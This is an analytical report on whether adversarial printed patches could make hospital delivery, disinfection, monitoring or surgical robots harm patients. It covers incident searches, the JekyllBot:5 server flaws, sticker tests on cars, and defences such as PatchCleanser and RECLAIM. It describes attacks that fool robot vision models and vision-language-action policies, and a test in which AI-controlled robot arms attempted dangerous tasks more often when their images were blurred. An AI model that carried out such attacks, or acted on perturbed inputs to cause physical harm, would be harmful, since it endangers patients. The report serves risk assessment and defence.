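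A limited search, which did not include regulators' incident databases, found no report of a hospital robot hitting a patient. *Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* reports 13 adverse events in a randomised trial, none of them serious or related to the robots. But the trial's percentages imply that it had about 72 patients, so it would probably have missed a harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

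Minor collisions may never enter the records. In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities*, staff in one unit gave a median rating of 3 for "collisions with the robot", compared with 1 in the other two units, yet the researchers reported no adverse events caused by it. The ratings don't show how many collisions took place. Research on hospital robots also tends to focus on other questions. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies, most of which used interviews, questionnaires or observation to find out how staff experienced the robots, which is a poor way to count injuries.

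### Ultraviolet disinfection

A disinfection robot can injure someone without touching them if its ultraviolet lamps come on while the person is in the room. The dose depends on how long the person stays and how close they are. Ultraviolet devices can damage skin and eyes, and slides from Xenex also list breathing problems among the possible effects. Xenex's LightStrike+ robot is only for unoccupied areas, according to regulatory information on Innolitics' website.

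A printed patch could contribute to an exposure only if a learned model checked the room for people and the robot relied on its output. None of the manufacturers' descriptions covered earlier confirms such a design. If one existed, the patients in most danger would be those who could not leave on their own, such as a sedated patient, who might stay under the lamps until the session ended. A motion sensor would also be less likely to detect someone lying still. Staff can prevent the exposure by checking the bed and bathroom themselves before closing the door.

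The robot could also cause harm by mistakenly detecting a person in an empty room. It would keep the lamps off, and the next patient might move in before the room was disinfected. This would happen only if staff missed the failed session and had not cleaned the room well enough by hand.

One search found no record of a disinfection robot exposing a person to ultraviolet light. For ultraviolet devices in general, the Virginia Department of Health asks people with burns to report them to the US Food and Drug Administration, so a record depends on someone linking the burn to the device.

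### Medicine and specimen delivery

The harm from a late delivery depends on what the robot is carrying. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes TUG robots that carried most of a hospital's medicines, but not controlled drugs or those that patients needed immediately. Power and cart faults sometimes put the robots out of service. A patch that stopped one of these robots could delay routine doses but not the most urgent ones. A late blood sample could still delay a diagnosis, or spoil so that staff had to take another from the patient.

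Robot deliveries sometimes fail even without an attack. Relay Robotics claims 30,000 deliveries a month and a success rate of 99.8%, which would leave about 60 failed deliveries a month across its hospitals. The company doesn't say what counts as a success. Staff could easily mistake a few extra failures caused by a patch for ordinary faults.

Hospitals that depend on robots may also have fewer people free to step in. PYMNTS quotes a medical assistant in Indiana who used to spend at least 90 minutes a day making 10 to 15 trips to the laboratory. If a hospital has given that time to other work, no one is scheduled to make those trips when a robot stops.

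Delivery to the wrong person is harder to cause with a patch. Staff enter the Chinese infusion robot's destination on a screen and it follows a programmed route, so the camera does not choose the ward. Panasonic (2015) describes four HOSPI robots at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that staff can open only with an ID card. If a patch made a robot like this stop at the wrong ward, a nurse with a valid card would still have to open it, take the wrong medicine and give it to a patient without checking the name. A robot that chose items with its own camera and arm would remove some of these checks, so a wrong label would matter more.

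### Patient monitoring

If a monitoring robot fails to detect a patient on the floor, a head injury or broken hip may go untreated until a nurse comes by. Searches found no test of a printed patch against a robot that checks for falls.

The patrol robot in Badalona detected falls poorly even without a patch. Nurses recorded all 14 of its fall alarms as false, and it missed three real falls because it was idle or in other rooms. An attack could have done little to make its fall detection worse. Gebellí and Ros suspect that the robot had a placebo effect on staff and patients. If its presence reassured staff and they checked on patients less often, its failures could do more harm, whether or not an attack caused them.

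The same robot found people with Google's MediaPipe, a model that anyone can download, so an attacker could compute a white-box patch against that model. But the robot also used thermal images, in which a printed pattern at room temperature would probably be hard to see.

False alarms could do harm in more automated systems. In the prototype by Kalaivanan and colleagues, a lead robot can respond to a fall by sending another robot with medicine, and a robotic arm can give drugs on a schedule or in an emergency. If a patch made the camera report a fall that had not happened, this system might deliver medicine or even give a dose unnecessarily. The team did not test this, and requiring a nurse to approve each dose would prevent the robot from giving an unnecessary one.

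### Learned surgery

Surgical instruments are often touching the patient, so a wrong movement can damage tissue before anyone can stop it. If we assume that an instrument moves at 20 mm/s and the surgeon needs half a second to take over, the instrument travels 10 mm in the wrong direction. Near an artery or the bowel, even a few millimetres could cause bleeding or a perforation.

The laboratory attack by Jin and colleagues used the video stream, not a printed patch. The surgeon can interrupt a wrong movement by taking control. Software could also limit how far the instrument may move before the surgeon confirms the next step, or limit its speed. At 5 mm/s, a half-second delay in stopping the instrument would allow 2.5 mm of movement.

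## Has this happened in a hospital, and how likely is it?

Searches found no report of anyone using an adversarial patch against a hospital robot. This is weak evidence of safety, because the searches were narrow and a hospital would probably not recognise such an attack. Tests on commercial cars are better evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed, and most of those cars resisted printed patches. In 2022, researchers also disclosed ordinary software flaws that could give outsiders control of a widely used hospital delivery robot, which gave attackers an easier way to misuse one than a patch.

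### Where people have looked

A news search in late 2026 for a patch attack on a hospital robot returned ten results, which covered laboratory studies and the 2022 software flaws. The search did not include the AI Incident Database, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) or the US Food and Drug Administration's records of device problems.

Other researchers have checked the first two of these for a wider range of attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database for real incidents caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, and found none. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed the case studies in MITRE ATLAS along with well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They kept eight cases, several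 of which were academic demonstrations. One used a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition, but the patch was significantly less effective against other face-recognition models.

An incident database can list a patch attack only after someone has identified the cause. If a robot bumps into a patient, staff will help the patient and perhaps call the manufacturer. The robot's records would show a missed detection whether the cause was a patch or glare from a window. To find a patch, someone would have to save the camera's images and compare them with the detector's output, and by then the attacker might have removed it.

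Apruzzese and colleagues found much more when they examined data from a working system. A cybersecurity company let them study its detector for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike the pages it had trained on, but in a small sample of the others, the researchers recognised tricks that attackers have used for decades. A hospital would need to review its robots' images in a similar way before it could say with confidence that nobody had tried a patch attack.

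There has also been little time for an attack. Moxi 2.0, the strongest candidate, has been in hospitals only since August 2026.

### What an attacker would need

To harm a patient with a printed patch, an attacker needs all of the following:

- **A motive.** The attacker cannot easily choose the victim, because the result depends on who is in the corridor when the robot passes.
- **Presence in the building.** The attacker, or someone helping, has to put up the sheet.
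- **A patch that works on the robot's model.** This takes a copy of the model or a patch that transfers from a similar one. Raff and colleagues cite research on realistic attacks with partial knowledge, which succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.
- **A lasting placement.** The sheet must stay up, facing the camera at close range, until the robot and a patient are there together.
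- **A robot that acts on the output.** If a laser scanner stops the robot anyway, fooling the detector achieves nothing. An attacker can't tell this by looking at the robot.

Employees and contractors could most easily meet these conditions. They know the robots' routes, and a technician might be able to copy the software or test a patch unobserved. But an employee who wants to hurt patients may also have access to medicines and records. A visitor can reach the corridor but is unlikely to have the model. Pranksters probably only want the robot to do something silly or stop, and they can stop many robots by standing in front of them.

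McKeon writes in *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare* that most attackers want money and have no incentive to harm patients or disrupt hospitals. The point about disruption is doubtful for extortionists, since a hospital may pay to end it. But extortionists need to threaten something a hospital will pay to protect, and a paper patch affects only the robots that pass it. The attacker also has to visit the building to replace it. McKeon gives no figures, so we can't tell from the article how the risk divides between attackers who want money and those with other motives.

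### Printed stickers on commercial cars

Carmakers already sell products that act on camera images, and researchers have tested several of them. The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. A later study of four cars found that an attack that works on one product seldom works on another.

For that study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented recent car models from popular brands. (This University of California, Irvine, group is separate from the two Wang teams that attacked OpenVLA.) They rebuilt three published attacks, used two public detectors to compute the stickers, then printed them and put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph, three times for each combination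 of car, sign, attack and detector.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid the stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to unfamiliar models. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, because an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time.

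Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had been in view for one second. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack meant to make the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once. For example, if an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, it hides a real sign 3% of the time (0.5⁵) and produces a false one 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

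But memory cannot explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every sticker, and the car the stickers fooled had it. Memory would also help less with patients than with signs, because patients move and the robot has to keep detecting them. A hospital robot with a long memory might avoid a parked bed more reliably but also wait longer for an obstacle that isn't there.

In an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the same group (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a detector's mistakes change what a whole car does. They filmed printed stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector missed them. They then reproduced these rates in a simulated car with software for tracking, planning and braking. The five attacks hid the sign in 45% of cases on average, and the most effective hid it in 71%,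 but the car did not cross the stop line in any run at 25 to 35 mph.

The attacks failed because they were weak at the distances that mattered. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and the detector still found one of the attacked signs 90% of the time at 15 to 20 m. The simulation may have been too easy for the car because it dropped detections at random, and tracking software has more trouble following a sign through a long run of misses than through scattered ones.

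When the team redesigned the attack around the car's braking distance, the car ran the stop sign more often, by around 70% according to the paper. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because their design didn't account for how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the original result as a reason to test attacks on complete vehicles. The same applies to hospital robots, whose short braking distances would let an attacker concentrate on the last metre or two.

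### Easier ways to do the same damage

Even a patch that works may not be worth the effort to an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that achieves their goal. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few attempts as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, citing a lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has evaded detection by computing gradients, the calculation used to optimise a patch. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove attackers never compute gradients.

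Raff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about white-box attacks. For example, someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. But the researchers think black-box and grey-box attacks that fool a model are realistic, and a printed patch that transfers to a robot's model would be one of these.

They also calculate when it is worth making a model more resistant to attack, which usually makes it less accurate. In their simplest version, the change is worthwhile only if accuracy falls by less than A × p, where A is the model's normal accuracy and p is the share of its decisions that are under attack. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of decisions, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. This assumes that every error does equal harm, which is unrealistic for bank fraud but more reasonable for a robot that fails to detect a patient.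 If attacks are rare, a small loss of accuracy could injure more people than the attacks would.

Simple interference such as blur can also be effective, without any computed pattern. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports a test by an American robot-safety company in which five commercial AI models each controlled two robot arms. The company gave the models dangerous tasks, such as pouring water into a toaster. The models attempted these tasks in 27% of trials with clear pictures, in about 88% when the pictures were blurred to imitate a poor lens, and in 97% when the company had digitally disguised the objects. The test measured whether a model refused a dangerous task, so it does not show that blur would make a robot hit someone.

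### JekyllBot:5

The best-documented security failure in hospital robots involved their network. In late 2021, Asher Brass, a researcher at the hospital-security company Cynerio, noticed unusual network traffic from an elevator at a client hospital. He traced it to the server that manages Aethon's TUG delivery robots. One server can direct from a dozen to over 100 robots, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022), and Aethon's robots were in more than 150 hospitals.

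Brass and his colleague Daniel Brodie found five flaws, which Cynerio named JekyllBot:5. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, scores their severity out of 10:

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-1070 | 9.8 | Take control of the robots without logging in |
| CVE-2022-1066 | 8.2 | Create administrator accounts, and change or delete other accounts |
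| CVE-2022-26423 | 8.2 | Obtain users' passwords in scrambled form |
| CVE-2022-27494 | 7.6 | Plant harmful code in the reports page of the control website |
| CVE-2022-1059 | 7.6 | Plant harmful code in another page of the same website |

Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) traces the flaws to one design mistake. The security checks ran in the user's web browser, and the server accepted whatever the browser sent without checking it. An attacker could set a robot's speed, cancel its deliveries, open its medicine drawers, call elevators and watch through its cameras. The attacker could also switch off the laser that the robot uses to navigate. A printed patch can't switch off the laser, which on many robots would protect a patient if a patch fooled the camera. Cynerio does not say whether a TUG would keep driving with its laser off.

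The client hospital had not connected its robots to the internet, but several other hospitals had. Cynerio writes that it could have controlled those robots from its own laboratory. It also describes sending commands to robots, but IT Brew reports that Brass said he never tried to exploit the flaws.

Cynerio reported the flaws to Aethon through CISA, and IT Brew reports that Aethon released fixes a week later. Version 24 of the server software fixed all five flaws. Aethon also checked that every site had an active firewall, and some hospitals needed new firmware and an operating-system update for their robots. CISA published its advisory in April 2022, and the US health department's HC3 relayed it to hospitals. CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting the flaws. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy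 Risks* (2022), although the researchers found the flaws before anyone reported an attack.

The table compares the flaws, as they were before the fix, with a printed patch.

| | JekyllBot:5 | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | On the hospital's network, or anywhere if the server was online | In the building, at least once |
| What the attacker has to know | Basic hacking | The robot's vision model or a similar one, and how to compute a patch |
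| Reach | Every robot on the server, plus elevators and doors | Robots that pass the sheet |
| Control | Direct commands | Usually a missed or false detection |
| Feedback | Live pictures from the robot | Whatever the attacker can see from the corridor |
| Remedy | A software update and a firewall | Removing the sheet, which leaves the model open to another one |

Before the fix, attacking over the network was better for an attacker than using a printed patch in nearly every respect. As hospitals fix such flaws, a printed patch becomes more attractive, because firewalls and passwords don't stop it.

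### Why patches could become cheaper

The main difficulty in a patch attack is getting a model to compute the patch on, and public models make this easier. Raff and colleagues point out that developers very often start from networks trained on the public ImageNet photographs, so an attacker can guess part of a product's design. If a manufacturer also uses the same vision software in every robot, one successful patch could work in every hospital that has one.

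A commercial product may also be more vulnerable to attack than the models in research papers. In the traffic-sign tests, the two successful attacks worked every time on one car, although the original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The owner could not have known this without testing the car.

Newer tests are closer to real conditions. In Cao and colleagues' test, a pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a phone filmed from an approaching car. The detectors found the person with over 90% confidence when the sheet was blank and failed completely when the patch was printed on it. The test covered only close range, and the detectors did not control the car.

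*Beyond Crash* (2026) steered a physical test vehicle with patches shown on a phone screen. In one setting, the average steering angle was close to zero without a patch, 20.5 degrees to the left with one patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with another. An attacker can also test patches on commercial AI models through their public interfaces, as *PhysPatch* (2025) did. This would help against a hospital robot only if the robot used such a model.

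An attack is still less effective when a single patch has to work in every frame. In simulated driving, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a collision rate of 38.4% when the attack changed each frame separately, but 13.6% with a single simulated patch. Attacks also transferred poorly between unrelated robot policies in the tests described earlier.

### Likelihood by type of robot

A harmful patch attack on any hospital robot seems unlikely for now. If one succeeded, it would be more likely to cause a needless stop than a collision, because one false detection may be enough to stop a robot. The ratings below are based on what manufacturers have disclosed, and they compare the robots with one another rather than give probabilities.

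| Type of robot | Likelihood today | Main reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot that avoids obstacles with lasers or depth cameras | Very low | A flat pattern hardly changes a distance measurement | Relying on a camera to detect people |
| Mobile robot with an arm and learned navigation, such as Moxi 2.0 | Low, with the most uncertainty | The maker has not disclosed how much the camera decides | A public vision model, or a model that follows written words |
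| Self-driving ultraviolet robot | Very low | On the documented model, staff clear the room and start the lamps | A camera model as the only check for people |
| Ultraviolet robot that staff move by hand | Close to none | It does not steer itself | A camera model that controls the lamps |
| Patient-monitoring robot | Low | The attacker would need a patch near the patient at the moment of a fall | Staff who check on patients less because of the robot |
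| Telepresence robot | Unknown | Searches found no account of what its cameras decide | Self-driving based on camera images |
| Surgical robot | Very low | The surgeon steers, and the patch would have to be inside the patient | Learned policies in clinical use |

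## Can the vision software be made to resist patches?

Present evidence suggests that vision software can be made only partly resistant to patches. Several published defences restore most of a detector's accuracy in tests with a fixed set of patches, but many fail once the attacker designs a patch to defeat them. Some defences come with a proof, but it covers only limited patches in single images. Researchers have tried four approaches: training the model on patched images, finding the patch and removing it, comparing masked copies of the image, and checking that the model's output stays consistent over time or between views. None of the teams discussed below reports a test on a hospital robot or a surgical policy.

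### Training on patched images

In adversarial training, the developer computes patches that fool the model and then trains the model to give the right answer despite them. In the notation used earlier, with θ for the model's weights, the computer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over p of L( f_θ( A(x, p, t) ), y ) ]

The inner part of the training is the patch attack already described. The outer part adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the patched pictures. Because the computer repeats both for every batch of pictures, training takes much longer than usual, but the finished model runs as fast as before. The developer has to choose the size, number and style of the training patches, and the model may not resist patches that differ from them.

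Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a Faster R-CNN detector this way to compare it with their own defence. (This is not the Liu team that made DPatch.) Training took ten passes through the photographs, each lasting about 32 hours on ten graphics processors. On photographs without a patch, the resulting detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 40.2%, compared with 49.0% for the ordinary detector. With a digitally inserted patch of 100 by 100 pixels, it was 18.6%, compared with 14.4%.

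The training therefore lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on clean pictures and raised it by 4.2 points on patched ones. If a point matters equally in both cases, patched pictures would have to make up more than 8.8 / (8.8 + 4.2), or about 68%, of the robot's images before the training did more good than harm. Newer training methods may do better than this 2021 baseline, but a manufacturer should still report how training affects accuracy on clean pictures.

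### Finding the patch and removing it

Software can also look for a patch, paint over it and pass the edited picture to the detector. The detector itself stays the same, so a manufacturer can add this defence to an existing product. Segment and Complete, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, works in three steps:

1. A small network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch. The team trained it on 55,000 patched pictures and then on patches designed to fool it.
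2. The software tries a square of each expected size at every position. If the square differs from the network's marks in no more than a set share of its pixels, the software marks the whole square.
3. It paints the marked area black and runs the detector.

The second step is guaranteed to cover the entire patch if the share of the patch's pixels that the network gets wrong stays within the allowed limit. If the limit is 20%, for example, the network can get 2,000 pixels wrong in a 10,000-pixel patch. The guarantee doesn't apply if the network misses the patch completely. The team assumed one square patch with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels, but the method also worked on circles, rectangles and ellipses.

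In digital tests with the 100-pixel patch, this defence raised the detector's score from 14.4% to 45.0% and left its score on clean photographs at 49.0%. The physical evidence is much more limited. In 138 photographs of real patches, the detector reported the object the attacker wanted in 11 (7.97%) without the defence and in three (2.17%) with it.

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, tried to do without assumptions about the patch's size, shape or number, and without training on known patches. PAD looks for two signs that part of a picture doesn't belong there. One is that the area has little to do with its surroundings, which the software measures as mutual information:

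I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixels in area A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once the neighbouring area B is known. The other sign is a difference in image quality, which the software detects by compressing the picture again at several settings and measuring how much each area changes. It combines the two results into a map, uses a general-purpose network called Segment Anything to find exact outlines, and blacks out the regions that overlap the map enough.

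The quality test seems better suited to digitally inserted patches than to printed ones. A robot's camera records a poster and the wall behind it through the same lens and compresses them together, so any difference in quality between them should be smaller. Jing and colleagues report good results in physical scenes, but an independent comparison was less favourable.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences from other groups. The table shows its digital results for four of them, averaged over 11 detectors. NAPGuard uses a network trained to detect patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not look like normal pictures.

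| Defence | Average precision for people under attack | Lowest result in any test | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Not given | None |
| Segment and Complete | 61% | 21% | 0.04 s |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 s |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 s |

A robot that processes ten images a second has 0.1 s for each. On the hardware used in the comparison, only two defences, NutNet and Segment and Complete, were that fast. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s would travel about 26 m while PAD processed one image.

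When the researchers photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone, several other defences overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches. A robot with this defence could therefore black out a nurse in its camera image and fail to detect her, even when there was no attack.

Defences that learn from examples also perform poorly against unfamiliar patches. Segment and Complete made no difference against patches that resemble ordinary pictures (the score was 73% with and without it), although these patches also did less damage. It scored only 4% against another kind of patch, worn as a cloak. Retraining on 56,400 more varied images raised this to 71%, even though none of them showed the cloak pattern. The same retraining raised the score of a different defence, Ad-YOLO, only from 18% to 22%. A manufacturer cannot assume that a defence that works against one collection of patches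 will work against another.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most fixed tests use patches computed against the detector alone. They therefore show little about how well a defence resists an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises the patch against the defence as well.

JPEG compression is a well-documented example of a defence that appears strong partly because it breaks the usual attack calculation. Compressing a picture removes some of a patch's fine detail, but it also rounds numbers, which prevents the computer from working backwards to find how each pixel should change. Attackers can get round this by compressing the picture normally when running the vision software, then calculating as if compression had changed nothing when working backwards. Liu and colleagues used this method, and a similar one against their own defence, with digitally inserted patches of 100 by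 100 pixels.

| Defence | mAP without a patch | mAP, fixed attack | mAP, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing the picture | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

In the fixed test, compression recovered 22.8 points. Against the adaptive attack, it recovered only 3.6.

Segment and Complete held up well here, but its designers chose the attack. In 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* easily bypassed it with adaptive attacks. The 2025 paper used different attacks and detectors, so the earlier result was not necessarily wrong. Still, the bypass shows why a designer's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence that nobody else can.

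PAD remained relatively robust in the 2025 tests. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of Segment Anything, a model which PAD uses, because it makes the attack hard to optimise. A better attack method might overcome that difficulty. They give a more lasting reason for the resistance of two other defences, Jedi and Zmask. Jedi looks for unusually dense detail and Zmask for excessive activity inside the network, and a patch that avoids these signs also loses much of its power. However, both defences scored below 60% in the fixed tests.

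A hospital visitor probably wouldn't know which defence a robot uses, so tests with fixed patches still give some indication of how well a defence would work against an unskilled attacker with a ready-made patch. An attacker with a copy of the robot's software would also have the defence, and the code for Segment and Complete is public, as is the code for PAD.

### Comparing masked copies of the image

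A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change a particular output, whatever the attacker knows. *PatchCleanser* does this for classifiers by covering parts of the picture and comparing the resulting predictions.

A made-up example with six squares in a row shows how the proof works. Each square has a score for how much it looks like part of a person: 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 2. The model adds up the scores of the unmasked squares and outputs "person" if the total is above zero. The attacker may change one square's score to any value. Mask A covers squares 1 and 2, mask B covers 3 and 4, and mask C covers 5 and 6, so one of the masks hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

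The developer starts with the clean picture and checks every pair of masks. The visible squares add up to 3 with masks A and B, 5 with A and C, and 3 with B and C. With only A, B or C, they add up to 8, 6 and 8 respectively. The answer is "person" every time, so the picture passes.

Now the attacker changes square 4 to −20. Without a defence, the total is −11 and the model answers "nobody".

| Mask | Total of the visible squares | Answer |
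|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 20 + 1 + 2 = −14 | Nobody |
| B | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 | Person |
| C | 2 + 1 + 3 − 20 = −14 | Nobody |

A simple majority vote would give the wrong answer. PatchCleanser instead tests the minority answer by keeping mask B in place and adding each of the other masks in turn. Both totals are 3, so the answer remains "person". The software accepts this answer because none of the second masks changed it.

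No other patch on one square could do better, for three reasons:

- **The single masks cannot all agree on "nobody".** One of them hides the patch, and the clean picture with that mask has already passed.
- **A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round.** One of the second masks hides the patch and brings back "person", so the answers disagree and the software rejects the minority answer.
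- **The software cannot fall back on a wrong majority.** It uses the majority only if no minority answer survives. If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would give a minority answer, and that answer would survive.

In a real picture, the masks overlap so that each possible patch fits entirely inside at least one of them. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. A grid of 36 masks gives 666 combinations to check, made up of 36 single masks and 630 pairs. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures. For 62.1% of the pictures, it proves that the answer stays correct against any single square patch covering 2% of the image.

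### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only patches up to the assumed size. With the 640-by-480-pixel camera from the earlier example, an A4 sheet at 1 m measures 67 by 95 pixels, or 2.1% of the picture. A guarantee for patches of up to 2% would therefore not cover the sheet once it was within about 1 m of the camera. The developer could assume a larger patch, but the masks would then hide more of the scene.

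The usual proof also covers only one patch, but an attacker can put up two. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading certified defences could not certify any 224-by-224-pixel picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. All these proofs assume that a patch changes only the pixels it covers, which would be false if a bright poster made the camera adjust its exposure.

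Masks can also hide the detail a network needs to recognise an object. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that with a normally trained network, PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures. In a smaller network, a single mask over the centre of the sign raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, because speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. Training the larger network on masked signs increased the certified share to 60.0% but reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 2.4 percentage points. All the patches were digital. A hospital robot that reads door numbers or medicine labels could have the same problem with masks.

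PatchCleanser's certificate also requires a clean picture with a known correct label, so the 62.1% is an estimate from test pictures, and a robot cannot use it to decide whether to trust the picture in front of it. Zhou and colleagues show that the check cannot simply be moved to the robot. If a patch has changed the model's answer, the copy with the patch hidden will give a different answer, and the check will fail. Their method uses up to four masks to avoid this problem. It gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of the pictures in which digitally inserted patches of 16 by 16 pixels had fooled the undefended model. The check took 34 hours for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 s each.

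These methods label a whole picture, but a robot looking for people needs a detector. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to that task. The software draws a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector twice, covering one side of the picture and then the other. If a patch covers a person's chest, for example, one of these runs may hide the patch and leave the person's legs in view. The software then merges the boxes from all the runs and removes duplicates.

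The robot can use the method without being given the patch's size, shape or position, but the method assumes that there is only one patch, and the developer must specify a size to calculate the guarantee. The guarantee is that a correctly labelled box will cover at least part of the object, which may be enough for a robot that has to avoid a patient. It does not cover false obstacles, and a patch that creates one would probably still work, because the software also keeps boxes that appear only in masked copies.

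ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as an earlier method and lost about 1% of performance on clean pictures. In the 2025 comparison, it scored 69% against one digital attack on YOLOv3, while NutNet scored 87%. So a developer may have to choose between a higher score against known attacks and a guarantee that also covers unknown ones.

### Checking over time and between views

A robot sees the same corridor many times, so its software can compare pictures and, as in the earlier examples, keep track of a person through a few missed detections. Two cameras can help in a similar way, because a patch that squarely faces one of them looks smaller or more slanted to the other. These checks don't depend on the size or number of patches, but they do depend on the attack failing in some pictures or in one of the views, and attackers optimise printed patches to work across many views.

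*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined a check over time with patch removal for a robot arm. The arm ran OpenVLA, the public vision-language-action model described earlier, with its weights unchanged. RECLAIM looks for areas of the picture that keep receiving a large share of the model's attention, discounting those where the robot's own arm and gripper should be. For up to five suspicious areas, it tries nine edits, such as blurring or painting the area grey, and runs the model on each edited picture. It favours an edit that draws attention away from the area and makes the model more certain of its next movement. It keeps the chosen edit for 20 steps, then tests it again alongside new ones.

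The team tested RECLAIM on 40 tasks in the LIBERO simulator, doing 80 runs without a patch and 240 with each kind of simulated patch.

| What was in the picture | Task success without RECLAIM | Task success with RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% | 67.50% |
| Patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.58% | 61.25% |
| Plain grey square | 67.92% | 59.17% |
| UADA, the main attack | 0% | 52.92% |
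| EDPA | 3.33% | 53.75% |
| RFAS | 0% | 54.58% |
| UPA | 8.75% | 38.33% |

Under the UADA attack, from Wang and colleagues' 2024 work on OpenVLA, RECLAIM succeeded in 52.92% of 240 runs. A version of PAD that the RECLAIM team had sped up succeeded in 40.83%, or 29 fewer runs. The paper also reports success on 95% of tasks, but it counts a task as a success if the robot completed it in at least one of six runs.

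The shuffled and grey patches did little harm, so the loss of more than eight points in those rows comes from the defence's reaction to them. On the longest tasks, success without any patch fell from 50% to 30%. The results for a second model, NORA, are less convincing. Its success rate under attack rose from 37.08% to 40.12%, but 40.12% does not match any whole number of successes in 240 runs. It would match 69 successes in 172.

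RECLAIM took 548.9 ms per decision on average, compared with 265 ms for OpenVLA alone and 2,420 ms with the faster PAD. Most decisions took about 263 ms, but the full check every 20 steps took 5.85 s. That delay is workable in a simulator or for an arm at a pharmacy bench, but a delivery robot moving at 0.8 m/s would travel 4.7 m in that time. Its developer could run the full check in the background, though the robot might then drive for several seconds before the software dealt with a new patch.

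A moving robot would also make the patch harder to find. In the simulation, each patch stayed in the same place in the picture, whereas a poster seen from a driving robot would shift. A fixed position suits a method that looks for steady attention and remembers where it made an edit. In tests without that memory, the software chose a new edit at every step and success fell to 4.17%.

Zhu and colleagues used precomputed patches and reported no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method could try to compute a patch that disturbs the arm's movements without holding the model's attention. Until someone tests this, the 52.92% figure applies only to attackers who have not designed their patch around RECLAIM.

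### False alarms

Software that looks for patches must also avoid reporting them in the many images that contain none. At ten images a second, a robot processes 360,000 images in a ten-hour day. If the software wrongly reports a patch in 0.1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms a day.

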